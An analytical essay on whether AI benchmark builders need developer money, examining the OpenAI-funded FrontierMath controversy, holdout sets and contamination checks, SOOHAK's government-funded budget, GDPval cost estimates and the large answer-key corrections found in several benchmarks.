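# Whether accepting developer money is necessary to build frontier-difficulty benchmarks

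## What the claim says and what it could mean

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks are so hard that only specialists can write the questions, and specialists cost money. In January 2025, FrontierMath, a leading test of advanced mathematics, set off a public dispute over whether that money has to come from developers, the companies that train the models. OpenAI had paid for the test, and its own models were among those taking it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that outsiders learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI, the nonprofit that built the test, replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that such work takes substantial resources and that it had approached "several potential funders"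 before it partnered with OpenAI.

### What makes a benchmark hard

Every benchmark has a builder who designs the test and publishes the results, a funder who pays for it, an owner of the questions, and a group of people who can see the questions and their solutions. A single university lab can fill all of these roles. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI built the benchmark and published the results, while OpenAI paid for it, owned the questions and could see most of the solutions.

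Builders keep writing harder tests because models catch up with the old ones. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, point out, and at that height the score says little about which model is better. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MMLU at all and favour newer, harder tests. (A developer may also drop a test for reasons of cost or positioning, as the same paper notes.)

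This is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define it as a benchmark's loss of the ability to reliably distinguish the top models. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's expected standard error and call the result R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. If a test has 400 questions, for example, the best model might score 92% and the fifth-best 88%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, as the effective test size. The standard error is then about 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which they class as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they studied showed high or very high saturation.

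That count depends heavily on the discount. Counting all 400 questions lowers the index in the example to about 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the discount, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. So the ranking seems reliable, but the figure of "about half" seems much less so.

A builder who wants a long useful life (the time between release and saturation) therefore aims high. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10% for the strongest models, and reports the more extreme advice of Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench: write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. There is a price for this. A test that every model fails cannot separate models either. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*,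 express the point as a formula for the discriminating power of a single question:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and φ is a curve that peaks where the two are equal. Exposure, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or become something developers optimise for. Following Press's advice means getting less information on the first day in order to get more later.

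Builders keep questions private because a model that has seen the answers can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. But privacy may not make a benchmark last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, though their sample included only four private ones.

FrontierMath shows how much labour a frontier-difficulty benchmark can take. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check and that someone guessing would get right less than 1% of the time. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem, but a second review of a random sample still found errors in about 1 in 20. None of the six models that Epoch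 tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems.

### The argument from cost and the argument from credibility

The case for taking developer money goes roughly like this:

1. Questions at the frontier of what models can do need scarce experts to write and check them.
2. Builders have to pay those experts.
3. Only developers will pay enough.
4. So developer money is necessary.

Premise 1 has decent support. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the cost of producing a question, C(θ), rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. A useful question has to be near the models' capability, c, so replacing a worn-out one costs about C(c), which rises as models improve. The steepness is an assumption, and their evidence for it is pay records from micro1, a platform that hires credentialed professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Most of these people earned more per hour there than in their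 main job, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest. But the records cover platform tasks in general, and a difference of that size does not make hard questions unaffordable for a foundation.

Premise 2 is less precise than it looks. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test across more than 100 subjects, drew on nearly 1,000 experts who competed for a prize pool, according to Epoch AI. The launch post, Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), also offered successful contributors co-authorship of the paper, so part of the reward was academic credit. What experts charge may also depend on who is paying. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong forum post that set off much of the dispute, one participant said that many people will work for less for a nonprofit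 than on a project that OpenAI has commissioned.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a claim about every other possible payer. Esposito and Zhang give a reason to expect a shortage of money. A good benchmark benefits everyone who relies on its scores, but a private builder captures only a fraction α of that value, so it invests less than would be best for society. But they conclude from this that governments should fund benchmarks. Developers, unlike other private payers, have a use for the product. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in the LessWrong thread that they benefit greatly from uncontaminated test sets. That would explain why developers are willing to pay, but it leaves open whether anyone else is.

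The opposing case has the same number of steps:

1. Developers that pay for a benchmark obtain access to it.
2. Access makes the scores doubtful.
3. A test with doubtful scores fails its purpose.
4. So builders should refuse the money.

The most obvious worry behind premise 2 is that a developer will train its model on the answers. Participants in the LessWrong thread spent more time on a subtler one. A developer that can run the test whenever it likes can try it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. In this way, the developer can use the test to guide the model's development without training on any of the questions. A developer that receives only a final grade from the builder benefits far less from the test. Esposito and Zhang add that, even without access to the test, a firm with influence over a benchmark has reason to push for topics in which its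 models are strong. That incentive grows as more depends on the score.

Premise 3 seems too quick to me​as stated, because doubt about one developer's score does not spread evenly.

If only OpenAI has seen the questions, comparisons between its model and a rival's are suspect, but the benchmark is still as good as before for comparing rivals with each other. The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also assumes that a doubtful test is worse than no test.

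The two arguments are compatible. If both are sound, nobody can build a hard benchmark that deserves trust unless another funder makes premise 3 of the cost argument false. Esposito and Zhang in effect recommend finding such a funder.

### Four readings of "necessary"

People who call developer money necessary may mean any of four things, and different evidence counts against each.

**(a) No hard benchmark can exist without developer money.** A single test that the strongest models mostly failed at its release and that no developer paid for would refute this. A good candidate is FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch's later collection of unsolved mathematics problems. It began as a pilot with a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, which appears in Epoch AI's *Funders*, the nonprofit's list of donors and clients.

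**(b) A given benchmark could not have existed at its size and date without developer money.** Refuting this takes evidence about the project itself, such as a rival offer of funds or enough uncommitted money in the builder's accounts at the time, rather than examples of other benchmarks. Epoch's remark about several potential funders is relevant, but it doesn't establish whether the others refused, offered less or were slower. One LessWrong commenter from outside the project suspected that Epoch would not have been working on the test at all without OpenAI.

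**(c) Without developer money, nobody can keep supplying new benchmarks as costs rise.** A benchmark that costs K and stays useful for L years costs K/L a year to replace. If K doubles while L halves, the yearly cost quadruples. A single grant-funded benchmark does not refute (c), since the grant may not be repeated. A series of replacements funded over several years without developer money would refute it, as would a design whose cost does not rise as models improve.

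**(d) The money must come with ownership or exclusive access.** A single developer that paid and received neither would refute this. For each problem in Open Problems, Epoch AI supplies a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though no solution is known yet. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* says that anyone may buy access to the verifiers and that Epoch alone owns the benchmark. OpenAI has bought access on those terms, so (d) is false as a rule about all developer payments. A defender could still reply that these sales cover only part of the cost, and that a developer paying all of it would ask for more.

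Reading (d) matters most to the credibility argument. If it is false, "developers that pay obtain access" describes only the contracts that builders happen to have signed, and the advice becomes to refuse the access rather than the money. Someone can consistently accept (c) and reject (d).

### What counts as developer money

Whether a benchmark is a counterexample to (a) depends on how broadly one defines developer money. The clearest case of such funding is a commission, in which the developer orders the test and may own the questions, as with FrontierMath.

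When a sale is open to all, as with the verifiers, the buyer's competitors can buy the same thing on the same terms. Selling verifiers also reveals no solutions, because none exist yet. The openness has meant little in practice so far, since Epoch AI names OpenAI as the only buyer.

Some developers give support in kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning model usage it would otherwise pay for. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot even take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Free usage lowers the cost of running a test but doesn't address premise 2 of the cost argument, because mathematicians need to be paid in money.

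Developer money can also fund a benchmark indirectly. Scale AI, which built Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sells expert-written training and test data, mainly to developers. Their spending can therefore help pay for such a project even if no developer takes part in it, and some of the companies Scale AI is grading are its customers.

Developer money can also arrive less directly, through donors who hold shares in developers. Epoch's largest donor, by the amounts on its list, is Coefficient Giving, whose money has come mostly from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. That may change after the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, when Coefficient Giving is likely to be one of the two main vehicles for new giving, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*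 (Smith, 2026). TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* infers that the budget for scrutinising developers would then shrink whenever their valuations fell.

This is a different worry from leaked questions, because a donor's shares don't give any developer the right to see a test. It is also hard to avoid, since Epoch itself invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. If "developer money" is defined this broadly, (a) is almost true by definition and no longer helps a builder decide whether to sign a particular contract.

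## How OpenAI came to pay for FrontierMath

Before OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's January 2025 clarification. Someone who says they advised on the pilot wrote on LessWrong that the team was then focusing on olympiad problems, the kind set in competitions for gifted school pupils, and said they had recommended moving up to research level. If that is right, the project may have become much more expensive after Friedman backed it, because far fewer people can write research problems.

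In its brief account of looking for a larger funder, Epoch says it approached several candidates and then partnered with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. In September 2024 Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, to work on the project, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November in a paper that did not mention OpenAI.

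Under the contract, Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI in public. Epoch asked for it before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of 20 December, when it announced o3, a new reasoning model, and the model's record FrontierMath score. That day Epoch published a fifth version of the paper, in which, as The Decoder reports, it thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". One LessWrong reader pointed out that "support" could mean many things besides money. Epoch did not mention in that sentence that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions, and it later conceded that it had not explained either point at the time.

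The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor wrote on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians behind the problems didn't know who was paying for them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. Glazer answered questions on Reddit, and Epoch published its clarification. In the business press, Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus had demanded that OpenAI disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and any competitive advantage it had gained from them. When Meyer's article appeared on 21 January, OpenAI had not yet answered his question about whether it had used its access in training o3.

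### The terms of the agreement

Epoch AI described the agreement in its clarification as follows:

- OpenAI owns the 300 problems, which Epoch calls typical of commissioned work.
- OpenAI has the problem statements and the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems. For those it receives the statements only.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the questions or answers with anyone else unless OpenAI gives written permission.
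- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could disclose OpenAI's involvement to the public.

The right to publish is the agreement's best feature for credibility. OpenAI paid for the test, but it gained no veto over publishing a bad score for its own model or a good one for a competitor's. The ban on sharing weakens credibility, because it prevented Epoch from giving Google and Anthropic the same material without OpenAI's consent. Doing so could have reduced OpenAI's advantage, though it would also have exposed the problems more widely.

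By Epoch's account, it needed OpenAI's consent to disclose the company's role, so OpenAI decided when the public would learn of it. OpenAI chose a time when it already had a record score to announce. The Decoder described an agreement that kept Epoch quiet until the o3 announcement, which sounds like a fixed date rather than a requirement for consent.

Besiroglu told LessWrong readers that Epoch also had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials in model training. Epoch left this promise out of its clarification, although it covers what critics feared most. Several readers urged Epoch to get it in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that a written version wouldn't reassure them much, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it and developers often don't notice what they are training on. Another reader thought a written promise would still help,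 since a whistleblower's evidence of a breach would then expose OpenAI to more legal risk.

Even if OpenAI kept its promise perfectly, it could use the test to choose between experimental models. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". One commenter found this believable because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before it announced o3. But McAleese's statement covered only those two existing models and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything for later ones.

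### Where Epoch's statements differ

Epoch's staff made several statements in quick succession, and these do not quite fit together.

Besiroglu's account and Epoch AI's clarification differ on what Epoch could tell its contributors. Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source", in a reply that Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reproduces. He also said that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab. Epoch AI stated in its clarification that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

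These statements are compatible if the contract protected OpenAI's name but not the fact that a developer was paying. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor about the developer funding, and was itself responsible for not doing so. It is less clear what Epoch could have said about access. Besiroglu said the contract also covered OpenAI's access to much of the data, and Epoch did not explain whether it could have warned contributors that an unnamed developer would read their solutions. Such access may matter more than the source of funding to someone deciding whether to write problems.

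The accounts of the holdout set differ more sharply. Besiroglu described it in the present tense, as a set unseen by OpenAI that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was "currently developing" it, and Epoch AI then said it was "finalizing" the set's 50 problems. So when OpenAI announced its o3 score in December, and for about a month afterwards, Epoch had no finished holdout set to check it against.

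The public accounts also differ on how much OpenAI would see. Search Engine Journal quotes Glazer promising to test o3 with OpenAI having "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems", a procedure he called airtight. Under the terms in the clarification, OpenAI would receive the statements of those problems. Both can be true if Epoch tests o3 first and hands over the problem statements later. But the protection would then be weaker for every later model, because OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the problems or study which topics come up.

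Glazer did describe one useful precaution. Epoch would choose the holdout problems at random from a larger batch it was adding to the benchmark, and produce them the same way as the others. This matters because a lower score on the holdout is evidence of contamination only if the holdout problems are no harder than the rest.

It is unclear who paid for the 50 holdout problems. According to a LessWrong commenter, Besiroglu said on Twitter on 20 December that the set was independently funded. In the clarification, Epoch said that OpenAI owned these problems too because it had commissioned them. If the commenter reported Besiroglu correctly, either somebody else paid for work that OpenAI had commissioned or the plan changed within a month, but Epoch did not say which.

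Haste might explain most of these differences, since Epoch's staff were answering many angry questions at once. But in all four cases, the earlier version made Epoch look better than the later one did.

### What the contributors said

According to the LessWrong post, contributors signed non-disclosure agreements at Epoch's request and avoided discussing problems by email or writing them up in online editors such as Overleaf, in case the text leaked into AI training data. The post says most of them believed that only Epoch would ever use their work. While they were taking these precautions, OpenAI had a contractual right to read the problems.

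*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post from the time, claims that a number of the mathematicians "would possibly have not contributed" had they known about the funding and the exclusive access. The claim is cautious and second-hand, and the post doesn't say how many mathematicians it applies to.

One contributing mathematician wrote in the comments below that post that they had guessed from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious candidate. They thought the work would advance AI capabilities more, relative to its benefit for safety, than their other research did, so they drafted an email withdrawing from the project. They never sent it, and in hindsight they thought they had been right to stay. This is one person's account, and that person had already more or less worked out the truth, so we can infer little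 from it about contributors who suspected nothing.

Not all the objections in these discussions were about money. Some commenters accepted a private test that Epoch applied to newly released models, but disliked OpenAI being able to run it whenever it wanted. Another accepted both the funding and the access and objected only to the concealment. Commenters also disagreed about why Epoch had kept quiet. One suspected that it did so because contributors would otherwise have declined. Another thought it just as likely that the employees who recruited mathematicians had not negotiated with OpenAI themselves, and that nobody had taken responsibility for passing the information on. Neither offered direct evidence.

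These complaints complicate the cost argument, in which developer money lets a builder hire more experts. If some experts refuse to work on a developer's terms, the money buys less than it seems to. How much less depends on how many would actually refuse, and the next stage of FrontierMath provides a little evidence on that.

### Tier 4 and its stricter holdout

OpenAI also commissioned an expansion of FrontierMath with harder problems. The original 300 make up Tiers 1–3, which start at undergraduate level, and the 50 new research-level problems became Tier 4. Scientific American reported that a mathematician could earn $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, failed to solve. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements that restricted their discussions to the encrypted messaging app Signal. To speed up the work, Epoch invited 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in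 May 2025, where they produced 10 problems that the model could not answer.

This was four months after the dispute. OpenAI's role was public knowledge by then, and Epoch had promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Epoch could evidently still recruit prominent mathematicians, but this doesn't show whether disclosure made recruiting harder, because the fee was high and Scientific American does not report how many people declined.

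Using o4-mini to filter problems for Tier 4 probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage at first. If a builder keeps only the problems that one company's model fails, that model starts with an artificially low score, and the company's related models may score somewhat lower too.

The access terms also changed. The following figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a 2026 newsletter, and cover the private problems as they stood before a large correction in June of that year. (Epoch has published the other 12 problems as samples.)

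| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problem statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| Solutions Epoch withholds | 53 (18%) | 20 (42%) |

Epoch therefore withholds a much larger share of the solutions in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* confirms that it also withholds the statements of those 20 problems, whereas OpenAI has every problem statement in Tiers 1–3. OpenAI thus accepted stricter terms for the second commission than for the first.

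The Tier 4 terms suggest that Epoch did not have to accept all the original terms to get OpenAI's money. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and a colleague who took no part in the negotiations inferred that he must have thought a better outcome was feasible. But OpenAI's position had changed by Tier 4. It already had most of the first 300 problems and their solutions, and after the criticism in January it had its own reasons to want a holdout that outsiders would trust. Epoch might not have obtained the Tier 4 terms in 2024.

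The holdouts allow a direct but rough check for contamination. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions it lacks. In Tier 4, by contrast, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those OpenAI has never seen. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test could easily miss a modest advantage from access. With only 53 solutions held out in Tiers 1–3, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.

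### The correction of June 2026

Many of FrontierMath's questions were wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June. The final count was higher, with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

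Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It removed another 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, leaving 338 of the original 350. The research-level problems in Tier 4 were about as unreliable as the rest. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 (38%), compared with 43% of those in Tiers 1–3.

At launch, a second review of a random sample had found errors in only about 1 problem in 20. The two reviews may not have counted the same things as errors, but a difference this large suggests that the early checks missed many of them. This supports part of the cost argument, because a builder has to pay for thorough checking as well as for writing the problems. It also shows that a developer's commission doesn't guarantee adequate checking. Because a wrong reference answer can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, the errors affected the scores of every company's models,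 whether or not the company had access to the problems.

OpenAI probably paid for at least part of the correction, although Epoch AI does not say so outright in its list of funders and clients or in its May notice. The list includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among Epoch's 2026 work with OpenAI. The name and year fit the correction well, but Epoch gives no sum or description there and does not link the audit to the June release. In the May notice, directly after announcing the review, Epoch wrote, "This project is supported by OpenAI." "Project" could mean the review or FrontierMath as a whole, which OpenAI had supported from the start.

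Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest donor, also gave $70,000 for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements" in March 2025, more than a year before the correction. Epoch doesn't specify which improvements the grant paid for. It at least shows that a philanthropic funder was willing to spend some money on a benchmark that OpenAI owned most of.

If OpenAI did pay for the audit, Epoch has depended on its sponsor's money both to build FrontierMath and to maintain it. That would matter for reading (c), which concerns the continuing supply of benchmarks, because an organization that can raise enough money to publish a benchmark may still be unable to maintain it.

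### Whether anyone else would have paid

Under reading (b), FrontierMath could not have existed at its size and date without developer money. The main evidence is Epoch AI's statement, in its clarification, that it had approached other funders before it partnered with OpenAI. Epoch did not name those funders, say how much it had asked for or what anyone had offered, or give reasons for any refusal. The only other backer it identified was Friedman, who funded the pilot, and it did not say that he had declined to pay for the full benchmark.

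Epoch also had reasons to prefer OpenAI that had little to do with a shortage of money. It valued the company's technical expertise and argued that working with industry sponsors makes a benchmark "more impactful for the AI field". A foundation offering the same sum could not have matched either advantage. Epoch says on its funders page that it aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants would, and that it puts any profit into its mission, mainly to subsidise its public research. If it already followed this policy in 2024, a commission from OpenAI could have been more attractive than a grant that only covered the cost of the problems.

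Epoch also had some money of its own. In April 2024, five months before it hired Glazer, Coefficient Giving gave it about $4.1 million in general support, which an organisation may spend as it chooses. One outside estimate put FrontierMath's cost between $400,000 and $2 million, at most about half the grant. But the grant probably had to cover salaries and research that Epoch had already planned, so spending a large part of it on mathematicians' fees would have meant giving up other work.

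So (b) is plausible for FrontierMath but unproven. Friedman's pilot shows that private money was available for a smaller version, and the commission shows that OpenAI was willing to pay for a large one, but neither shows what the next-best offer was. To settle the matter, Epoch would have to publish the offers it received in 2024 and how much of its general funding was still uncommitted.

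## What a hard expert-written benchmark costs

Builders seldom publish their budgets, so the claim that only developers can afford difficult benchmarks is hard to test. SOOHAK, a mathematics benchmark from May 2026, is an exception. As with FrontierMath, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the hard problems, and most of them signed non-disclosure agreements and gave up their rights to the text, but a government paid for SOOHAK.

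### SOOHAK's budget

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a main set of 439 problems and an easier companion set of 702, SOOHAK-Mini. In the main set, 340 "Challenge" problems range up to research level. The other 99 have no valid answer, because of a contradiction or a missing assumption, and a model gets credit only for pointing out the flaw. These 99 probably cost little, since Son and colleagues took them from submissions they had rejected.

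The project set aside $260,000 for the writers. It paid only for questions it accepted, at $36 to $3,623 each, and nobody could earn more than $20,000. Writers could take money, co-authorship of the paper, or both. The five highest earners, mostly professors working on Challenge problems, received $68,000 in total. Five students submitted 434 questions, most of which ended up in the companion set.

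Son and colleagues also bought 112 of the 340 Challenge problems in bulk from ScienceBench, a separate project that collects PhD-level exercises, at a price they do not give. At least one AI model had already solved each of these problems, which make up a third of the Challenge set. This made them easier to check than the rest, because reviewers could compare the model's reasoning with the author's.

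Excluding the purchased problems and the 99 flawed ones, the pool covered about 930 questions, at an average of $280 each. That average underestimates the cost of a hard problem because most of the 930 were easy. If the whole pool had gone to the 228 Challenge problems written for the project, the average would have been about $1,140.

South Korea's science ministry gave the project about $550,000. If the writers' pool came out of that grant, the writers received a little less than half of it, and the remaining $290,000 or so had to cover everything else, including the ScienceBench purchase, reviewing and professional translation between English and Korean. The entire grant divided by the 340 Challenge problems is about $1,600 per problem.

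The ministry that sponsored SOOHAK does not train models, but it had a stake in the benchmark. It was running a national competition to build Korean AI models and wanted SOOHAK for a round that would eliminate some of the teams, so it had a reason to pay for a test that was fair to every team.

The organisers' employers are harder to classify. They include universities, a government agency, several Korean technology companies and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for training open language models. EleutherAI and CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, also provided computing power for some of the evaluations. Son and colleagues don't say which of the companies train models, or whether any had a stake in a competing team. But none of these organisations made any of the eleven models in the published comparison, so on the evidence available, no developer paid for SOOHAK.

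It is less clear whether the benchmark is hard enough to count as frontier-difficulty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best on the Challenge problems, with 30.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 26.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10.4%, and the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi 2.5, scored 13.9%. Every model failed the same 124 of the 340 problems. The strongest models tested therefore failed most of the set, though newer ones would probably do better.

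FrontierMath was much harder at its launch, when no model solved more than 2%. Son and colleagues screened most of their Challenge problems only against open models, because they preferred a larger set to a harder one. An automatic classifier also labelled 146 of the 340 as olympiad or undergraduate in style. A sceptic could count only the 124 unsolved problems as hard, which would raise the grant's cost to about $4,400 per problem. That is a lot for one question, but the total is still $550,000.

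### An outsider's estimate for FrontierMath

The outside estimate of $400,000 to $2 million for FrontierMath comes from a LessWrong commenter, who worked from two of Epoch's job advertisements. The advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, a base rate of $2,000 a month for full-time contractors, and a salary that would come to about $100,000 for the project lead. They also implied a benchmark of about 1,000 problems. OpenAI commissioned only 300, so the sums need redoing:

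| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fee per problem | $300 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Contractors, three months each | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Overhead | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Total for 1,000 problems | $400,000 | $858,000 | $2,190,000 |
| **Total for 300 problems** | **$190,000** | **$403,000** | **$1,140,000** |
| Total per problem, for 300 | $633 | $1,343 | $3,800 |

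The middle figure, for example, is (100,000 + 300 × 500 + 10 × 2,000 × 3) × 1.3.

These totals are an outside commenter's estimate, recalculated with a better problem count, not figures from Epoch's accounts. The commenter guessed the overhead and the number of contractors, and the high case assumes that 60 mathematicians worked full-time for three months, which seems unlikely. But the estimate has no separate line for reviewers, software or running the models.

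The low figure of $190,000 is probably too low for a finished benchmark of 300 research problems, since Epoch received $200,000 for just the pilot of another benchmark. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, gave that money in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, its list of donors and clients. He explained in Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* that it would go towards model usage, labellers, a software engineer and part of the researchers' salaries.

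The middle figure, about $1,300 per problem, is close to the cost of SOOHAK's Challenge problems, which was at most $1,600 each. Both methods are weak, so their agreement is only mild evidence, but both give totals in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even the high figure is just over a quarter of Epoch's April 2024 general support grant.

Harder problems cost more. The $7,500 fee for a Tier 4 problem was 7.5 times the top advertised rate. But Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the fees total at most $375,000, compared with $300,000 for the original 300 problems at the top advertised rate.

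If questions are more expensive, a builder can order fewer of them, but the scores will be noisier. For a model that can solve half of such problems, the standard error is about 3 percentage points on a test of 300 questions and about 7 on a test of 50. A short test may be good enough to show that models have reached a new level, but it is much worse at ranking two models of similar strength.

### What GDPval's reviewers may have cost

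GDPval is OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that it cost at least $500,000 to produce. Their calculation for each occupation is:

30 tasks × 5 reviews × (109/60) hours × mean hourly wage

Adding up all 44 occupations gives $566,296. This corresponds to about 12,000 hours of work at $47 an hour, or $429 for each task.

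The estimate is weak, and Wan and colleagues rate their own confidence in it as "low-to-medium". To estimate the time needed to review a new task, they used the 109 minutes that experts took on average to grade a model's answer. They also assumed ordinary wages, but Esposito and Zhang's pay records suggest that experts often earn more for this kind of work.

The $566,296 covers only review, because OpenAI did not report how long the tasks took to write. If each task took eight hours to draft, a made-up but not unreasonably high number, writing would add about $500,000 and roughly double the total.

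A high estimate of GDPval's cost suited Wan and colleagues, because they were comparing GDPval with their own machine-written questions, which cost less than $1,000. Even so, their estimate is probably too low. A developer was therefore willing to spend at least about as much as the Korean ministry did, but this isn't evidence that others couldn't spend that much.

### Checking the answers

Builders may underestimate the cost of review more often than any other part of the budget, partly because of how they select hard questions. A builder that keeps the questions models get wrong will also keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Stricter filtering could therefore increase the share of faulty questions among those that remain.

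SOOHAK's reviewers sensibly used model solutions to catch errors. When a model produced a coherent solution that disagreed with the author's, they sent it to the author and asked for clarification. Son and colleagues corrected 87 submissions this way. An outside organisation then flagged about 5% of a random sample, which Son and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the error rate. That may be optimistic, because FrontierMath's first sample check gave a similar figure before the much larger correction of June 2026.

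Having several people review every item doesn't guarantee a clean test either. Ninety-three software developers reviewed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with three separate annotators for each task. Epoch AI still estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, and it now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Physics is a more extreme example. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, physicists reviewed 250 supposedly wrong answers that AI models had given on physics benchmarks and found only 12 genuine physics errors. On CritPt, one of the six tests in the study, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second allowed four attempts and covered only the 54 challenges that the physicists kept. Still, a good part of the apparent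 difficulty came from bad questions and bad grading. A builder that skimps on review may therefore overestimate how long its benchmark will stay useful.

Epoch now also audits benchmarks built by others. Stewart (2026) announced the project, Benchmark Reviews, in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The reviews classify each benchmark as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information to judge.

It is not clear who pays for Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews. Epoch's list of donors and clients has no entry for them, and it lists the "FrontierMath Data Audit" with OpenAI as separate work. Epoch says it funds its benchmarking mainly from the same grants and donations as the rest of its research, with dedicated grants and commissions for certain projects. The most likely source is therefore philanthropy, through general support. If so, Epoch can review the benchmarks that developers favour without developers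 paying for the reviews, although some developers remain its clients for other work.

### Comparing models with people

Builders often test people on the same questions so that readers can interpret a model's score. SOOHAK's human baseline was cheap. Son and colleagues recruited 25 people in five teams, gave them 4.5 hours and paid them $340, or $8,500 in total if that was the fee per person. The teams worked on 79 problems, only 30 of them from the Challenge set, and together solved 50.6%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8%.

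This cheap baseline does not measure what specialists can do with enough time. The team of researchers with doctorates did worse than the best undergraduate teams, which Son and colleagues attribute to the time limit favouring people trained in mathematics contests. Giving specialists enough time would cost much more. At SOOHAK's hourly rate, having one person spend eight hours on each of 300 problems would cost about $180,000, nearly as much as the low estimate for all of FrontierMath.

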